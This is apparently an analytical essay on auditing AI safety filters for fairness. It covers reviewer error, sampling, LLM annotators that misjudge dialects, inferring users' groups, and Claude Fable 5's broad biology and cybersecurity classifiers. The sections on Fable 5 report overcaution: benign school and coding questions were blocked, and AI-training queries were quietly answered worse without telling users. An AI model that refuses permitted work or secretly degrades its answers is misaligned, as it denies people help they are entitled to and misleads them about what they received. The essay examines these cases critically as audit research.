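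In the second row, the filter does discriminate against group B, but the reviewers share its bias and confirm 16 of its 107 wrong flags. This raises group B's hit rate above group A's, so the ordinary outcome test would miss the discrimination and suggest that group A faces the lower threshold. Eleven wrong confirmations would be enough to close the gap between the hit rates.

In the last row, the reviewers don't understand group B's slang and miss some of the group's misuse. The filter treats the two groups alike, but both comparisons wrongly suggest that it discriminates against group B.

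Reviewers' errors can also distort a comparison of cases at the cut-off. In the earlier example of implied thresholds, 10% of group A's borderline requests and 2% of group B's were misuse. If reviewers wrongly confirmed 8% of group B's innocent borderline requests as misuse, the measured share for group B would be 2% + 0.08 × 98% = 9.8%, almost the same as group A's.

Fogliato and colleagues suggest calculating how much labelling error it would take to overturn a result. They mostly consider errors in one direction, where some real offences never enter the record. If *α* is the share of all a group's requests that are misuse but that reviewers labelled harmless, then

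measured hit rate ≤ true hit rate ≤ measured hit rate + *α*/flag rate.

In the last row of the table, the reviewers missed 15 cases of misuse among 1,000 requests, so *α* is 1.5%. The flag rate is 10%. An auditor who knew only these figures could conclude that group B's true hit rate is between 35%, if all the missed cases were unflagged, and 50%, if all of them were flagged. Since group A's 40% is inside that range, the auditor shouldn't report discrimination.

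The researchers applied this method to the COMPAS data from Broward County, assuming for illustration that white defendants actually reoffended at the rate recorded for black defendants. With the rates equal, most ways of distributing the unrecorded offences among white defendants widened the racial gaps in the tool's error rates, even though people often blame those gaps on different rates of reoffending.

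### Comparing reviewers with an expert

To measure labelling errors, Bakalar and colleagues have an expert in the written policy judge some of the posts that ordinary labelers have judged. They treat the expert's answers as the truth and calculate the labelers' false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR). They then use signal detection theory, a model from psychology, to work out how much evidence the labelers require before deciding that a post breaks the policy.

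The theory uses the same two bell curves as the faster threshold test, but the signal is now the labeler's impression of a post. The distance between the curves, *δ*, is called the **separation**. The labeler reports a violation if the impression is stronger than *x*, the **criterion**, measured from the centre of the harmless curve. If Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the curve below it, then

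- *x* = Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR)
- *δ* = *x* − Φ⁻¹(FNR)

The criterion is a point on an arbitrary scale. To turn it into a probability, the auditor also needs *φ*, the share of harmful posts among those the labelers see:

implied threshold = 1 / [1 + ((1 − *φ*)/*φ*) × exp(−*xδ* + *δ*²/2)].

Here are invented results for reviewers who judge requests in standard English and two dialects. In each case 20% of the requests are misuse.

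| Requests in | FPR | FNR | Criterion | Separation | Implied threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 5% | 20% | 1.64 | 2.49 | 40% |
| Dialect 1 | 15% | 10% | 1.04 | 2.32 | 16% |
| Dialect 2 | 15% | 40% | 1.04 | 1.29 | 29% |

The reviewers can tell harmful from harmless requests in dialect 1 almost as well as in standard English, but they confirm misuse on much weaker evidence. They act as if missing a case were 5.3 times as bad as a wrong confirmation, compared with 1.5 times in standard English. Clearer instructions might fix this, and Bakalar and colleagues cite evidence that labelers change their thresholds when given incentives. In dialect 2 the false positive rate is the same as in dialect 1, but the reviewers can't tell the two kinds of request apart, which is a bigger problem. Clearer instructions won't help much if the reviewers don't understand the dialect.

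Easy cases also affect the implied threshold less than they affect the error rates. Suppose the reviewers saw 1,000 requests in dialect 1 and then see 800 more that are obviously harmless. Their false positive rate falls from 15% to 7.5%, although they are no more careful. The implied threshold falls only from 16% to 13%.

The method depends on a good estimate of *φ* for each group. If half of the requests in dialect 1 were misuse, the same error rates would imply a threshold of 43%, and the apparent bias would disappear. Two bell curves also don't fit every set of posts. Bakalar and colleagues give the example of a set made up of obviously violating, obviously benign and ambiguous posts, for which the model gives wrong thresholds. A low separation also doesn't show why labelers do badly. The posts may be hard to judge, or the labelers may care less about one group's posts and rush through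 them.

The greatest weakness of reference labels is probably the expert who assigns them. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) ranks the people who label content by how far the company trusts their decisions, with the policy's writers at the top and ordinary reviewers at the bottom. But someone can know a policy perfectly and still misread a dialect. If the expert and the reviewers misread it in the same way, the reviewers will appear to have made no mistakes. The reference labels for a dialect should therefore come from people who speak it and have learned the policy.

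### Requests that nobody reviews

Providers have little reason to review requests that their filters let through, so they usually don't know how many of those were misuse. This is a case of **selective labels**, where an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) gives the example of bail, where a court never learns whether a defendant kept in jail would have returned for trial. Doctors call a similar problem verification bias, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). If only patients with a positive first test get the definitive one, nobody finds out how many ill patients the first test missed.

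In the running example, the filter catches 18 cases of misuse in group A and misses about seven. An auditor who reviewed only the flagged requests would find the 18 but would not know about the rest.

An auditor who has reviewed only flagged requests can still calculate the hit rate. If misuse is rare, the auditor can also closely approximate the false positive rate by dividing the number of wrong flags by all requests instead of all benign ones. But estimating the base rate of misuse, or the share of misuse that the filter misses, requires reviewing unflagged requests too. Appeals can't replace that review, because they come only from users who were flagged and chose to complain.

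Statistical adjustment can't make up for missing labels either if a whole range of scores has none. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact estimates only under two conditions. Among cases with the same recorded data, whether a case has a label must be unrelated to the true outcome, and every kind of case must have some chance of being labeled. A provider that reviews only flagged requests breaks the second condition, but it can meet both by choosing requests for review at random.

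Reviewing a random sample of requests takes a lot of time when misuse is rare. If one request in 10,000 is misuse, a provider that reviews 300,000 requests at two minutes each will spend 10,000 hours to find about 30 cases, and chance alone could make the count 20 or 40. A group that sends 10% of the traffic and misuses the system as often as everyone else will account for only about three of the 30. To have an 80% chance of detecting that one group's misuse rate is twice another's, say two in 10,000 against one, the provider would need to review roughly 235,000 requests from each group.

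Reviewers' mistakes are an even bigger problem at such low rates. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to forbidden content. They calculate that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule and reviewers wrongly flag 0.1% of the rest, about half of the reported violations will be false. If misuse occurred in one in 10,000 requests, the same reviewers would report about 330 cases among 300,000 requests, and about 300 of those would be innocent. If they wrongly flagged 0.2% of innocent requests in one dialect, they would report about 630 cases among the same number of requests, and its speakers would seem to misuse the system almost twice as often as everyone else.

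A standard correction, due to Rogan and Gladen, is

true rate = (measured rate − *f*)/(*r* − *f*),

where *f* is the reviewers' false positive rate and *r* is the share of real misuse they recognize. It works badly when misuse is this rare. If the measured rate is 0.11% and *f* is 0.1%, the true rate is about 0.01%, but an auditor who believed that *f* was 0.105% would get half that. It is safer to have experts check all 330 reported cases, which adds little to the cost of 300,000 reviews. The experts will remove most of the false reports but won't find the misuse that the first reviewers missed.

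### Sampling by score

A provider can find more misuse with fewer reviews if it samples high-scoring requests more heavily and then corrects for the uneven sampling. Suppose a group sends ten million requests, of which 1,000 are misuse, and the provider can review 100,000 of the ten million.

| Score | Requests | Misuse | Reviews | Misuse found (expected) | Each find represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
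| High | 10,000 | 600 | 5,000 | 300 | 2 cases |
| Middle | 100,000 | 300 | 20,000 | 60 | 5 cases |
| Low | 9,890,000 | 100 | 75,000 | 0.8 | 132 cases |

A plain random sample of 100,000 would yield about ten cases, and its estimate of the total would have a standard error of about 316. The stratified sample should yield about 361 cases, with a standard error of about 122. A plain random sample would need nearly seven times as many reviews to be that precise.

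A fairness audit needs to include low-scoring requests, even though they account for most of the remaining uncertainty. If the filter fails to recognize misuse in some dialect, that misuse will have low scores, and an audit that left out low-scoring requests would conclude that the dialect's speakers hardly ever misuse the system. The provider should also sample each group separately, because a small group may otherwise barely appear in the sample.

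Dobi and colleagues use a smoother version, in which an item's chance of selection rises with its score and its number of views but never falls to zero. For three kinds of forbidden content, this raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. In a simulation where the scores became less accurate, the estimates grew less precise but stayed unbiased. In the same simulation, the setting that favoured high scores most strongly gave a range of uncertainty 2.9 times as wide as the setting Pinterest uses, because a few heavily weighted items dominated the result.

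### Language models as reviewers

Pinterest has a language model label the samples, at less than a tenth of the cost of human review, and people check a random subset of the labels. This method would suit a provider with hundreds of thousands of requests to review, but the language model may share the bias of the filter it is checking.

Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, had 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, label 20 short messages written in both standard and African American English. Eighteen models labeled the African American English versions toxic more often, and the average gap across all 19 was 9 percentage points. Twenty messages is a small sample, but the direction of the gap was consistent across models from nine organizations. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) had six open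 models label thousands of real tweets as positive, negative or neutral. Translating the tweets into standard English changed the label for 15% to 53% of them, depending on the model. This study tested sentiment rather than misuse, and imperfect translation may account for some of the changes.

Törnberg warns that the usual check, comparing a model's labels with a small set of human ones, is unlikely to reveal such bias. Suppose the set has 500 requests, of which 25 are in a dialect, and the model errs on 5% of the standard English requests but 20% of the dialect ones. Its overall error rate is 5.75%, low enough that the problem would go unnoticed. The provider needs enough expert-labeled requests in each dialect and should report each dialect's error rate separately.

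Adding more models helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often AI judges make the same mistakes. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, together they provide about as much information as

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. On a dataset about safety, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had a correlation of 0.60, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Judges from different companies shared about as many errors as judges from the same company. Combining strong models with weaker open ones provided more independent information. The study didn't look at dialect, so the correlation there could be higher or lower.

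The risk is probably greatest when the filter and the reviewer are versions of the same model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI judges overrate models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same family, because a judge accepts a wrong answer when it would have made the same mistake. A reviewer that misreads a dialect the same way the filter does will confirm the filter's wrong flags, as in the second row of the earlier table, so the audit will miss them.

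A different kind of software may not solve this either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialized decision models and found that their errors were correlated too. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open moderation systems in eleven languages on harmful messages and harmless ones that resembled them. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system told the two apart less accurately than individual native speakers did.

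Before relying on an AI reviewer, a provider can run a paired-prompt test on it by submitting the same requests in standard English and in each dialect, without saying whether the filter flagged them. If the reviewer confirms misuse more often in the dialect version or in the standard one, its labels can't show whether the filter treats speakers of that dialect fairly, and people who know the dialect will have to review those requests.

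## Finding out which group a user belongs to

An auditor can't compare groups without knowing who belongs to them, even with a reliable verdict on every flag. AI providers rarely record users' race, religion or native language, so an auditor of real traffic has to ask users or infer their group from clues such as their name or writing style.

### Asking a sample of users

The provider surveys randomly chosen users, inviting them to state their race, religion or first language, and an outside body keeps the answers. The provider tells that body which accounts it flagged, using code numbers instead of names, and gets back only each group's flag rate. Similarly, *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains that American lenders may ask applicants to state their race voluntarily, but only to check compliance with fair-lending law, not to decide on the loan.

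The result will be wrong if flagged users answer the survey less often than other users. Suppose a filter flags 2% of group A's users and 4% of group B's. If flagged members of group B are half as likely to answer as everyone else, perhaps because they no longer trust the provider, group B's measured rate falls to about 2% and the gap disappears. Surveying people first and counting their flags afterwards avoids much of this problem.

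Surveys also need to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 2% and 4% at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor needs about 1,140 answers from each group. If group B makes up 5% of users, a random survey would need about 23,000 answers in total.

### Names and addresses

American regulators have estimated borrowers' race from surnames and addresses, and a later version of the method adds first names. The calculation starts with a group's share of the population and adjusts it for each clue. Suppose 12% of people are Black. Someone's first name is three times as common among Black people as among others, their surname is twice as common, and Black people are four times as likely as others to live in their neighbourhood. Multiplying the starting odds of 12 to 88 by 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 gives a 77% probability that this person is Black. This method assumes that the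 clues are unrelated within each race, which is seldom quite true.

A chatbot provider often has less information about which group a user belongs to. ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats when Eloundou and colleagues studied it in 2024. People also choose which name to give. In a survey cited in the same study, 19% of job applicants had altered their names because they worried about discrimination. The users who most expect unfair treatment may therefore be the hardest to assign to a group by name.

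### Dialect, account settings and test accounts

A dialect classifier can label messages without using any personal details. These labels are almost exactly what is needed to test how a filter treats messages written in a dialect. They are less reliable for testing how it treats a group of people, because many members of the group will write to a chatbot in standard English and some outsiders use the group's slang.

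Providers usually know an account's language and country, which is enough to test whether a filter treats requests in Arabic worse than requests in English. They can infer little about native language or ethnicity from this data, since a Nigerian engineer who sets her account to English looks like any other English-language user. Comparing users in Nigeria with users in Canada wouldn't solve this, because they may ask for different things.

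An outside auditor can avoid putting users in the wrong group by creating test accounts, choosing each account's group, name, language, location and history, and sending the same requests from all of them. Over several weeks, these accounts could also show whether a provider adds extra checks to some of them sooner than to others, which a single pair of prompts can't. But like paired prompts, test accounts show only how a filter reacts to the chosen signals, and a fictional user can't pass a provider's identity check.

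### How wrong labels distort a gap

Suppose groups A and B are equally large, the filter flags 2% of A and 4% of B, and the auditor puts 20% of each group's members in the other group. Of every 100 users labelled A, 80 really belong to A and 20 to B. The measured flag rates are then

- labelled A: 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 4% = 2.4%
- labelled B: 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 4% = 3.6%

The true gap of 2 percentage points appears as 1.2. In general, if the errors have nothing to do with flagging,

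measured gap = true gap × (1 − *a* − *b*),

where *a* is the share of users labelled A who really belong to B, and *b* is the share of users labelled B who really belong to A. An auditor who knows both shares can divide by the term in brackets to recover the true gap.

The distortion is worse for small groups. If group B makes up 10% of users and the auditor still misassigns 20% of each group, 69% of the users labelled B actually belong to A. The 2-point gap then appears as less than 0.6 points, which an auditor could easily dismiss as chance.

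Errors can also exaggerate a gap if the clue used to assign groups, such as dialect, is itself related to being flagged. Suppose the filter reacts only to features of writing that the auditor's dialect classifier also uses. It flags 4.67% of users who write that way and 1.33% of those who don't, whichever group they belong to. If 80% of group B and 20% of group A write that way, the filter still flags 4% of group B and 2% of group A, a true gap of 2 points. The auditor still misassigns 20% of each group, but now measures a gap of 3.3 points instead of 1.2, because the members of group B wrongly labeled A write in standard English and are rarely flagged.

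Chen and colleagues give a similar example from lending. A bank approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and nobody in a poor one. The rich neighbourhood has 70 residents of race A and 30 of race B, and the poor one has 30 of race A and 70 of race B. The bank therefore approves 70% of race A and 30% of race B, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who assigns everyone the majority race of their neighbourhood will measure a gap of 100 points.

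The researchers then tested this on about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, where the applicants' races were on record. Assigning race by neighbourhood overstated the gaps in approval between white applicants and black or Hispanic ones. Stricter rules about whom to classify made the overstatement worse. When the researchers required a 90% probability before assigning a race, they left out 63% of the applicants.

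### Bounds instead of a single estimate

An auditor can use the probabilities directly instead of labeling each user. The **weighted estimate** counts a user with an 80% probability of belonging to group B as 0.8 of a member of B and 0.2 of a member of A. The **regression estimate** fits a straight line relating flags to the probability of belonging to B, then takes the difference between the line's values at 0% and 100%.

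Here are both estimates for the two examples with equal groups, where the true gap is always 2 points.

| What determines the flags | Gap between labelled groups | Weighted estimate | Regression estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real group membership | 1.2 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Writing style | 3.3 | 2.0 | 5.6 |

The regression estimate is right in the first case and the weighted estimate in the second, and the truth is never outside the range between them. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, prove that with accurate probabilities and enough data, the two estimates bound the true gap from below and above under two conditions:

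- Among people with the same estimated probability of belonging to group B, the system flags real members of B at least as often as others, on average.
- Among real members of the same group, the system tends to flag people with higher estimated probabilities at least as often as people with lower ones.

If both tendencies run the other way, the estimates swap roles. If only one does, the true gap can lie outside the range.

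Both conditions are plausible for a filter that misreads a dialect, but a provider should check them. It could survey a few thousand users and compare their answers with the estimated probabilities. It could also use the answers to correct probabilities that are too high or too low.

Without such conditions, the bounds can be too wide to be useful. Suppose the auditor labels 1,000 users A and 1,000 users B, with the 20% error rate from before, and the filter flags 24 of the users labeled A and 36 of those labeled B. Since 200 users with each label belong to the other group, the 60 flagged users could all be in A or all be in B. The true gap could be anywhere from 6 percentage points against A to 6 points against B. Elzayn and colleagues found that such worst-case bounds couldn't determine which group the tax agency audited more.

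### Race and tax audits in the United States

Their study is the best model for using inferred race to audit flagging. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) doesn't collect taxpayers' race, so the researchers estimated it from first name, surname and neighbourhood for about 148 million tax returns for 2014. The IRS had audited about 780,000 of those returns.

To check the estimates, they matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina's voter records, which include self-reported race. The probabilities were reasonably accurate, and both conditions for the bounds held. Matches with voter records in six other states gave similar results.

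The weighted estimate was that the IRS audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The regression estimate of the gap was 1.34 points. By these estimates, Black taxpayers were between 2.9 and 4.7 times as likely to be audited as other taxpayers.

In the researchers' main breakdown, about 70% of the gap came from differences in audit rates among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. About a fifth arose because Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit and the IRS audits claimants more than other taxpayers. Black claimants were 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely as other claimants to be audited, and the difference remained when the researchers compared people who had underpaid by similar amounts.

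Software selects most of these cases without using race, so the researchers looked at what it was designed to find. The IRS says its main programme for auditing claimants is meant to find people who claim too much in credits. The researchers used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers to simulate other ways of choosing whom to audit. Black claimants were selected more often than others when the software looked for excessive credits, but less often when it looked for the most unpaid tax of any kind. This was because the people who underpaid most were typically hiding business income, and they were disproportionately not Black.

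The choice of target may not explain the whole audit gap. Black claimants did overclaim credits more often, but the gap was larger than this difference would imply. The researchers suggest that the available data, such as records of who has custody of a child, may predict mistakes less well for Black taxpayers. They couldn't test this on the actual software because its details are confidential.

Removing group labels from a safety filter's inputs doesn't make the filter neutral. A provider that finds a gap between groups should examine which kinds of misuse the filter targets as well as how accurately it detects them.

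### Provider tests that use names

OpenAI's main published work on fairness to users varies the user's name instead of inferring anyone's group. Eloundou and colleagues took 1.1 million English prompts from ChatGPT Plus subscribers and had OpenAI's models answer them again as if the user had a different name. They compared typically male names with typically female ones, and typically white names with typically Asian, Black and Hispanic ones. GPT-4o then judged whether the differences between replies reflected harmful stereotypes.

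The quality of the replies did not differ significantly by gender or race. Harmful gender stereotypes affected fewer than 0.1% of pairs of replies to random prompts, but the rate exceeded 2% when users asked GPT-3.5 Turbo for a story. The results for race are less certain because GPT-4o's ratings of stereotypes correlated well with those of human judges for gender (0.86) but only weakly for comparisons of Hispanic and white names (0.34).

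Stereotypes were also about twice as common when the user's name came from ChatGPT's stored memories as when it came from a profile the user had written. An auditor who tests only one of these sources could underestimate the effect.

The study provides little evidence about unfair scrutiny. By chance, the models sometimes refused a prompt under one name and answered it under another, and these refusals made the much rarer stereotypes hard to measure. The researchers removed refusals from the main analysis and checked them separately, but the paper doesn't appear to report refusal rates by name. They also acknowledge that changing the name can't reveal bias against a group's writing style or choice of topics.

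OpenAI used a narrower version of the test in its 2026 system card for GPT-5.6. A user gives a typically male or female name, then makes one of more than 600 requests chosen because they tend to produce biased replies. GPT-4o again rates the replies for harmful stereotypes. OpenAI divides the result by ten to estimate the rate in ordinary use, since it considers the requests about ten times as difficult as normal traffic. This version doesn't compare races or measure refusals.

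OpenAI could fairly easily adapt the 2024 method to safety filters by replaying real borderline prompts under different names and counting refusals and blocks. A classifier that never receives the name would pass automatically, but some do receive it, since Anthropic's also check stored memories.

### The dispute over privacy

People object to inferring sensitive traits because a provider that estimates each user's race or religion creates a list that hackers could steal, a government could demand, or the provider could use to decide whom to flag. Some users have deliberately kept this information private. The provider would also guess wrong about others, who could then be mistreated over a religion they don't follow.

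Detecting a disparity between groups requires some information about who belongs to them. The IRS's software didn't use race, and researchers could detect the racial gap in audits only by estimating taxpayers' race. Refusing to collect or infer such traits protects users from misuse of that information, but it also leaves them unable to prove that a system treats their group unfairly.

An audit doesn't need a permanent label on every account, however. It needs only totals, because

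group's flag rate = overall flag rate × (group's share of flagged users / group's share of all users).

A group's flag rate can be calculated from the overall flag rate and the group's shares of all users and of flagged users. For example, if a filter flags 3% of users, and group B makes up half of all users and two thirds of flagged users, the filter flags 4% of group B. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) builds on this idea with quantification, a technique that estimates a group's share of a sample instead of deciding which individuals belong to it. Training the estimator still requires people whose group is known, but they can be volunteers.

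Dividing the work between teams also helps. In the tax study, Treasury economists matched the voter records in a closed environment, left out information about voting and political party, and gave the other researchers only anonymous results. A provider could similarly keep group estimates away from the staff who run its filters, and delete the estimates after the audit.

With such precautions, occasionally studying a sample of users raises a much weaker privacy objection than labelling every account. The objection remains serious for very small groups. If only three members of a religious minority appear among the flagged users, publishing the group's flag rate could help someone identify them. The provider would have to withhold that rate or combine the group with others, so it couldn't show whether its filter treats that minority fairly.

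## Filters that block whole topics and the professions they affect

A filter can burden one group far more than another without any information about who is asking. When it blocks a whole topic, the burden falls on people whose work involves that topic, so an auditor can detect it without names, surveys or a dialect classifier.

Suppose a filter flags 90% of biology requests and 0.5% of everything else. It will flag 54% of requests from a virologist who asks about biology 60% of the time, and 2.3% of those from a novelist who asks about it 2% of the time. Neither a paired-prompt test nor a benchmark test that adjusts for topic will detect this gap. But the virologist still has a complaint, because the filter can't take into account her good reason for asking.

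### Claude Fable 5 at launch

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. When a classifier fired, the weaker Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic routed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, and later said the launch filter blocked "almost all biology queries".

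Anthropic's classifiers had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic said it no longer trusted that approach because well-funded attackers might seek help with risky research and newer models can do more real scientific work. In one test, models of Fable 5's class, with no training for the task, outperformed specialized protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. That skill is useful for gene therapies, which use such viruses to deliver their payload, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

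Anthropic explained in August that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. Biologists were no worse off than they would have been under a delay, because Opus 4.8 still answered them, but they were worse off than other customers, who got the new model in June at the same price.

Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a switch to the weaker model, but the rate for any one profession could differ widely from this average. For example, if biologists started 3% of sessions and all of those switched, along with 1% of everyone else's, the overall rate would be about 4%.

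### The safety margin

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains the reasoning behind such broad filters. Because classifiers miss some dangerous requests and people try to trick them, Anthropic sets the classifiers to fire on some requests that it knows are probably benign. It calls these requests the **safety margin**. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch, knowing that this would frustrate users.

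For cybersecurity, Anthropic has published what it wants the classifiers to do with four kinds of request:

| Kind of request | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
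| Benign | Debugging, patching, analysing logs, teaching | Allow, apart from mistakes within the safety margin |

Penetration testers attack a client's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. Most of that job falls in the second row, which Anthropic describes as "part of the day-to-day work of cybersecurity professionals". Anthropic adds that legitimate and harmful cases differ in who is doing the work and with what authorization. The text of a request seldom shows who the user is or what they are authorized to do.

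The filtering also affected people who weren't security specialists. In late June, after outside researchers reported a weakness in the safeguards, Anthropic trained a stricter cybersecurity classifier. It acknowledged that the new version flagged more benign requests during routine coding and debugging.

Filters also affected AI researchers. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, Fable 5 at first gave people who asked for help training frontier language models worse answers without telling them. After a backlash, Anthropic replaced this with a visible switch to Opus 4.8. An audit that counted refusals would have missed the degraded answers. Even after the change, Understanding AI judged Fable 5's filters almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model.

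### An outside test of the launch filter

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* dates from the first days after the launch, no later than 11 June 2026. It used the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam for language models. Fable 5's classifier blocked 43 of the 120 questions (36%), while Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

| Subject | Blocked by Fable 5's classifier |
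|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 of 15 |
| Philosophy | 0 of 15 |
| Econometrics | 0 of 15 |

One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes. Another asked how long muscles take to rebuild an energy store after hard exercise.

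With only fifteen questions per subject, the true block rate for virology could be anywhere from about 48% to 89%, even if the questions were a random sample, and a subject with no blocks could have a true rate of up to 20%. The study emphasizes that the classifier blocked high-school biology more often than virology, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. The overall figure of 36% depends on the choice of subjects and isn't an estimate for ordinary traffic. Chance can't explain the main result, though, which is that the classifier blocked 32 of 45 questions in school biology, chemistry and medicine, and none of 45 in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics.

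The same filter affected professional testers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI got refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and 55.56% when each refusal counted as a failure.

Vals AI's result for cybersecurity looks inconsistent with the zero blocks out of 15 on computer security. The most likely explanation is that the classifier blocks practical tasks but not questions about textbook facts, which would affect practitioners rather than students.

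The effect of a flag also depended on how a person reached the model. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 usually took over after a flag, so a scientist typing into the app got a weaker answer. Through the API, a flag produced a refusal unless the developer had turned on the fallback, so a laboratory whose software called the model could get no answer at all.

### What the August revision changed

On 7 August 2026 Anthropic announced a new biology classifier that, in its own testing, cut biology-related switches from Fable 5 to a weaker model by about 85%. Staff had rewritten the rules that define harmless uses, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier. Anthropic expected the biggest improvement on schoolwork and everyday questions, such as what a lab result means, and promised clinicians more help too. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular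 design still went to the weaker model, which by then was Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

The 85% figure counts all switches, whether or not the request was harmless, so it isn't a false positive rate. It also doesn't show who benefited. Suppose the launch filter blocked 1,000 biology requests, 850 from patients, students and doctors and 150 from research laboratories. Unblocking all of the 850 and none of the 150 would cut the total by 85% without helping the laboratories. Anthropic hasn't published the real split, but the topics it still blocks suggest that laboratory scientists gained least.

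Anthropic counts a false positive when the classifier flags content outside its intended scope, and that scope includes dual-use research. A harmless question from a vaccine researcher can therefore go to the weaker model without counting as an error. As of September 2026, Anthropic listed biology among the categories with its lowest false positive rates. If it used the same definition for that list, an auditor who counted every harmless request the filter blocks would get a higher rate, possibly much higher.

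### When a very low threshold is defensible

Anthropic argues that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, while a false flag somewhat reduces the quality of what the user gets. If missing one case of misuse is 9,999 times as bad as a false flag, the filter should flag anything with more than a 0.01% chance of being misuse.

If a filter receives 100,000 toxicology requests, 50 of them misuse, and cannot tell them apart, each request has a 0.05% risk of being misuse. That is above the threshold, so the filter should block them all. Its hit rate will then be only 0.05% by design, and it will block 1,999 innocent requests for every case of misuse.

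I find this argument persuasive for some of what Fable 5 blocked. Captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, came from research on components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A drug developer and a poisoner might ask about such components in identical words.

That argument doesn't justify blocking a school question about giraffes and natural selection. Nobody can build a weapon from the answer, so the risk is far below 0.01% and even a very cautious threshold would let the question through. A filter that blocks it has misclassified a harmless question. Anthropic's own account of the August revision supports this reading, since it credits the new classifier with better distinguishing benign questions from dual-use ones. The risk of catastrophe can justify using a crude filter for a few weeks while a better one is trained, but that justification weakens the longer the crude filter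 stays in place.

To be justified, a filter must also prevent harm. If any textbook or rival model would give the same help, the filter burdens honest users and prevents almost no harm. Anthropic applies this principle in cybersecurity, where it aims to block the discovery of flaws that other widely available models can't find, and to allow the rest.

The right threshold also depends on what happens when the filter wrongly flags a request. If the user only gets a slightly weaker answer from Opus, the threshold can be lower than if the user gets a refusal. A threshold that is reasonable in an app that switches models can therefore be too strict in a product that returns an error.

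None of this excuses different thresholds for different groups within a topic, because the possible catastrophe is the same whoever asks.

### Letting professionals identify themselves

The filter blocks the virologist because it lacks information about her profession, which she can supply through verification. In the toxicology example, suppose verified scientists send 60,000 of the 100,000 requests and account for three of the 50 cases of misuse. The misuse rate for their requests is 0.005%, which is below the threshold, so the provider can allow them.

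The other 40,000 requests now contain 47 cases of misuse. Their misuse rate has risen from 0.05% to 0.12%, although nobody's behaviour has changed. The rate rises further as more honest professionals verify, which gives the provider more reason to keep blocking an honest scientist who can't pass the check.

OpenAI started its scheme for security work in February 2026, alongside the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the reason: a request to find vulnerabilities in some code could come from someone repairing it or from someone planning to attack it. The scheme now operates under the name Daybreak and has two levels, Blue and Red. According to OpenAI, an individual applicant needs:

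- an eligible paid plan
- Advanced Account Security, a stricter form of login
- at least one approved physical security key (a passkey stored on a phone or computer doesn't count)
- a successful identity check, which people under 18 can't pass

Existing users had to meet the plan and security requirements by 1 October 2026 to keep their access. Blue access reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but OpenAI's Astra model keeps its standard safeguards unless the user has Red access.

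Meeting the requirements doesn't guarantee approval. OpenAI also considers the intended use, the risks, and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". That last criterion measures influence and has little to do with risk. It could favour an engineer at a large security firm over the only IT worker at a rural clinic, even if both are equally trustworthy. Some rejected applicants can try again, but support staff can't override the decision or give details of the checks behind it.

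Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is for people whose legitimate defensive work triggers the safeguards on Opus. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives life science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, but not Fable, with more permissive biology safeguards.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex fault

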